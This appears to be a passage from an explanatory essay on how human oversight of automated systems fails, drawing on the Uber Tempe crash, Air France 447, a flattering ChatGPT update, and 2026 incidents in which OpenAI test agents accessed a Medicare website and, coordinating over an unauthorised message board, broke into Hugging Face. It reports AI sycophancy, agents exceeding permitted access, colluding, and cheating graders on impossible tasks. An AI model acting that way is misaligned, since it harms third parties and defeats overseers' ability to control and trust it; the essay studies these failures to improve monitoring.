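OpenAI's staff were responsible for checking the update before release. It did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but none formally reported flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' impression and released the update.

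The good result in the user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn that kind of rating. The expert testers were a more independent check.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see the problem. On the night of Sunday 27 April it changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. But the model had learned this behavior in training, and the new instructions did not change its weights. On Monday OpenAI therefore began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

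OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good. It called its diagnosis an early assessment. To measure how much the ratings contributed, it would have to train the same update without them and compare the two versions.

### A test driver who looked away

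On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes the road as dry and lit by street lights.

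The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the board's findings as quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. At about 43 mph, the car covered more than 100 metres in that time. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The driver got no alert until a fraction of a second before the impact. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

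According to Fortune (2019), the driver was looking down at a video on her phone. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber, which was responsible for supervising her. A camera inside the car recorded drivers, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. Fortune reports that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

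The driver, like the volunteers in Parasuraman's experiments, had a reliable machine to watch and something else to look at. Uber could have expected some drivers to stop watching, and it already had the recordings it needed to identify them.

When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it put two employees in each car, kept the emergency braking on and monitored its drivers more closely. It also told the board that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case, because the claim is Uber's own and concerns a crash it already knew about. The board also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require a safety assessment from companies that test automated driving systems on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) responded to that recommendation.

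### A takeover that went wrong

The crew of Air France Flight 447 were monitoring their aircraft when its autopilot disengaged on 1 June 2009. They had just over four minutes to recover it but failed, and all 228 people on board died.

The French air accident investigators' *Final Report* (BEA, 2012) describes how, when ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. The pilots then destabilised the flight path with their control movements. They did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, and they were late to recognise that the aircraft was leaving its path.

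The captain of Air France Flight 447 had left the cockpit shortly before the autopilot disconnected, so two copilots had to take over, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). They could see that the autopilot had disconnected and that the speed readings were unreliable. They could also hear a stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither of them mentioned the warning, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

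The stall warning later became misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. This one did fail obviously, but the crew still could not work out what to do. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so the people who decided what pilots should practise were partly responsible. Regulators and the manufacturer also knew about the probes. AVweb reports that Europe's aviation safety agency had studied earlier icing incidents and decided not to make replacement compulsory. Airbus and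 Air France had started changing the probes two days before the accident.

After the crash, the agency ordered airlines to replace the type of probe involved. The investigators recommended that pilots regularly practice flying by hand at high altitude and recovering from a stall.

The autopilot did not learn from experience, so simulator practice based on this accident would not go out of date as it could with a machine that learns.

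### An intrusion that went unnoticed for weeks

On 18 June 2026, US time, an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was testing the model internally, without the usual safeguards of a public product, on a task that required it to research public spending on medicines.

The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November 2026.

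| Australian dates | State of oversight | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | No sign that anyone had noticed | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told the government | 29 |
| 10 to 15 September | The agency responsible for Medicare received the warning, confirmed the weakness and took the site offline | 5 |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have found it slightly earlier. Its email on 10 September went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. These delays embarrassed the government, but reading the email at once would have shortened the 88 days by only a day and a half.

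OpenAI was responsible for its agent, and the agency, Services Australia, was responsible for the website. OpenAI had records of the agent's actions but found the intrusion only in a later review covering billions of test and training runs. Services Australia had logs but began investigating only after the email. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

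OpenAI attributed its four-week delay to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Checking first can prevent a mistaken warning, but the eventual email was apparently still wrong. It said the review had found no evidence of access to credentials, whereas SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that the model had downloaded login details. Neither account suggests that the model reached patients' records, and the government described the effect as minor.

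At the hearing, Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations even before it fully understands an incident. He also said the company now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for forbidden contact with the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* links this to a later case, which OpenAI reported to New South Wales within 48 hours. But SMARTmania lists an intrusion in New South Wales, added on 4 October, among those from June. If it is the same case, the 48 hours measure only how quickly OpenAI reported an intrusion it had discovered, not how quickly it would detect a new one.

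The government set up a taskforce and asked for the statistics to move to a newer, better-protected website. It is also considering compulsory reporting of such incidents.

### More agents than people were following

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents using an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them took part in the attack.

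OpenAI's research and security staff were responsible for supervising the tests. OpenAI describes in its technical report what the staff could see and how they responded.

| Date | Visible to OpenAI's staff | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff let the test continue |
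| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service, which had failed the night before | Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public report of a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked them to the break-in the next day |

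People in different OpenAI teams had noticed parts of the problem more than six weeks before the break-in of 11 to 13 July, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests had connected them. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. The July repairs reflect a similar view, since staff closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests.

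Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board, but agents had made a new one by 8 July. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier board was in use. It may have learned the habit during training, in which case clearing a server would not have removed it from the model's weights, or new agents may have had the same idea independently.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, too many for people to follow by reading. At ten seconds each, one person would need nearly five 40-hour weeks to read them all. The investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, also had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

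OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well the software would detect the next one. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

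The feedback was also faulty. In the test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of these tasks were impossible. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors, who found that an agent got the same failing grade for admitting defeat as for being caught cheating. If a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and one cheat in 20 goes undetected, cheating on an impossible task scores 0.05 on average, while honesty scores 0. Deducting 0.1 for each cheat the grader catches would lower the average score for cheating to −0.045.

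Training may have made this worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found models had sometimes been rewarded for using forbidden methods. The company now trains models to report broken tasks or stop safely. It requires monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

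On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its handling of these incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that in a later episode, on 20 September, OpenAI detected within minutes that another agent was outside its permitted environment, but let it run for two more hours before people intervened. If that is true, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting such problems but was still too slow to stop them. No court has tested the claim. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

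Most of what the public knows about the oversight of these tests comes from OpenAI. METR's agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. METR wants fuller inquiries that trace misconduct to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that such inquiries could take weeks or months. Unlike OpenAI, the Tempe and Air France investigators had no part in the operations they examined.

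### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The Hugging Face break-in showed that trained staff may let a test continue even after an alarm has led them to the right agents. A case can also show which remedy is likely to help. Better sensors would have made little difference on 27 June, when staff let the test continue, but a rule requiring them to pause it might have helped.

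Such paths look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. To judge the decision of 27 June, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. If 999 in 1,000 had, letting the test run was an understandable mistake, though stopping it might still have been right because of what was at stake. In Tempe, an attentive driver, a second employee or working emergency braking might each have prevented the death, but an investigator cannot tell from one crash which of these would prevent the most deaths elsewhere.

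Cases also cannot show how often oversight fails, because people mainly hear about failures that somebody discovered and disclosed. California alleges that OpenAI told its investigators about more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's further claim that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Other incidents may remain undiscovered, as the Medicare intrusion nearly did.

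Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate without a suitable total to compare it with. 80 incidents among the billions of runs OpenAI has searched would make failure look extremely rare. But the Hugging Face break-in counts as one incident and involved 700 agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, and if the number was 35,000, 2% of them joined the attack. Neither figure gives the risk for an invoice system, which has different tasks and safeguards.

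A case also cannot show whether people working alone would have done better. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, and that most road deaths can be linked to human error. That is about one death for every 89 million miles driven. If a test fleet drove three million miles and killed one person, its observed death rate would be about 30 times the average. But with only one death, the 95% confidence interval would run from one death per half a million miles to one per 118 million, so the fleet could still be safer than ordinary traffic.

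The same problem arises in judging how well pilots take over from the autopilot. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and landed safely. An airline has to count those flights too, and compare crews with different training. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents would start to build similar records, but companies would also have to report how many runs they supervised, how they searched for failures and how often staff stopped a failure in time.
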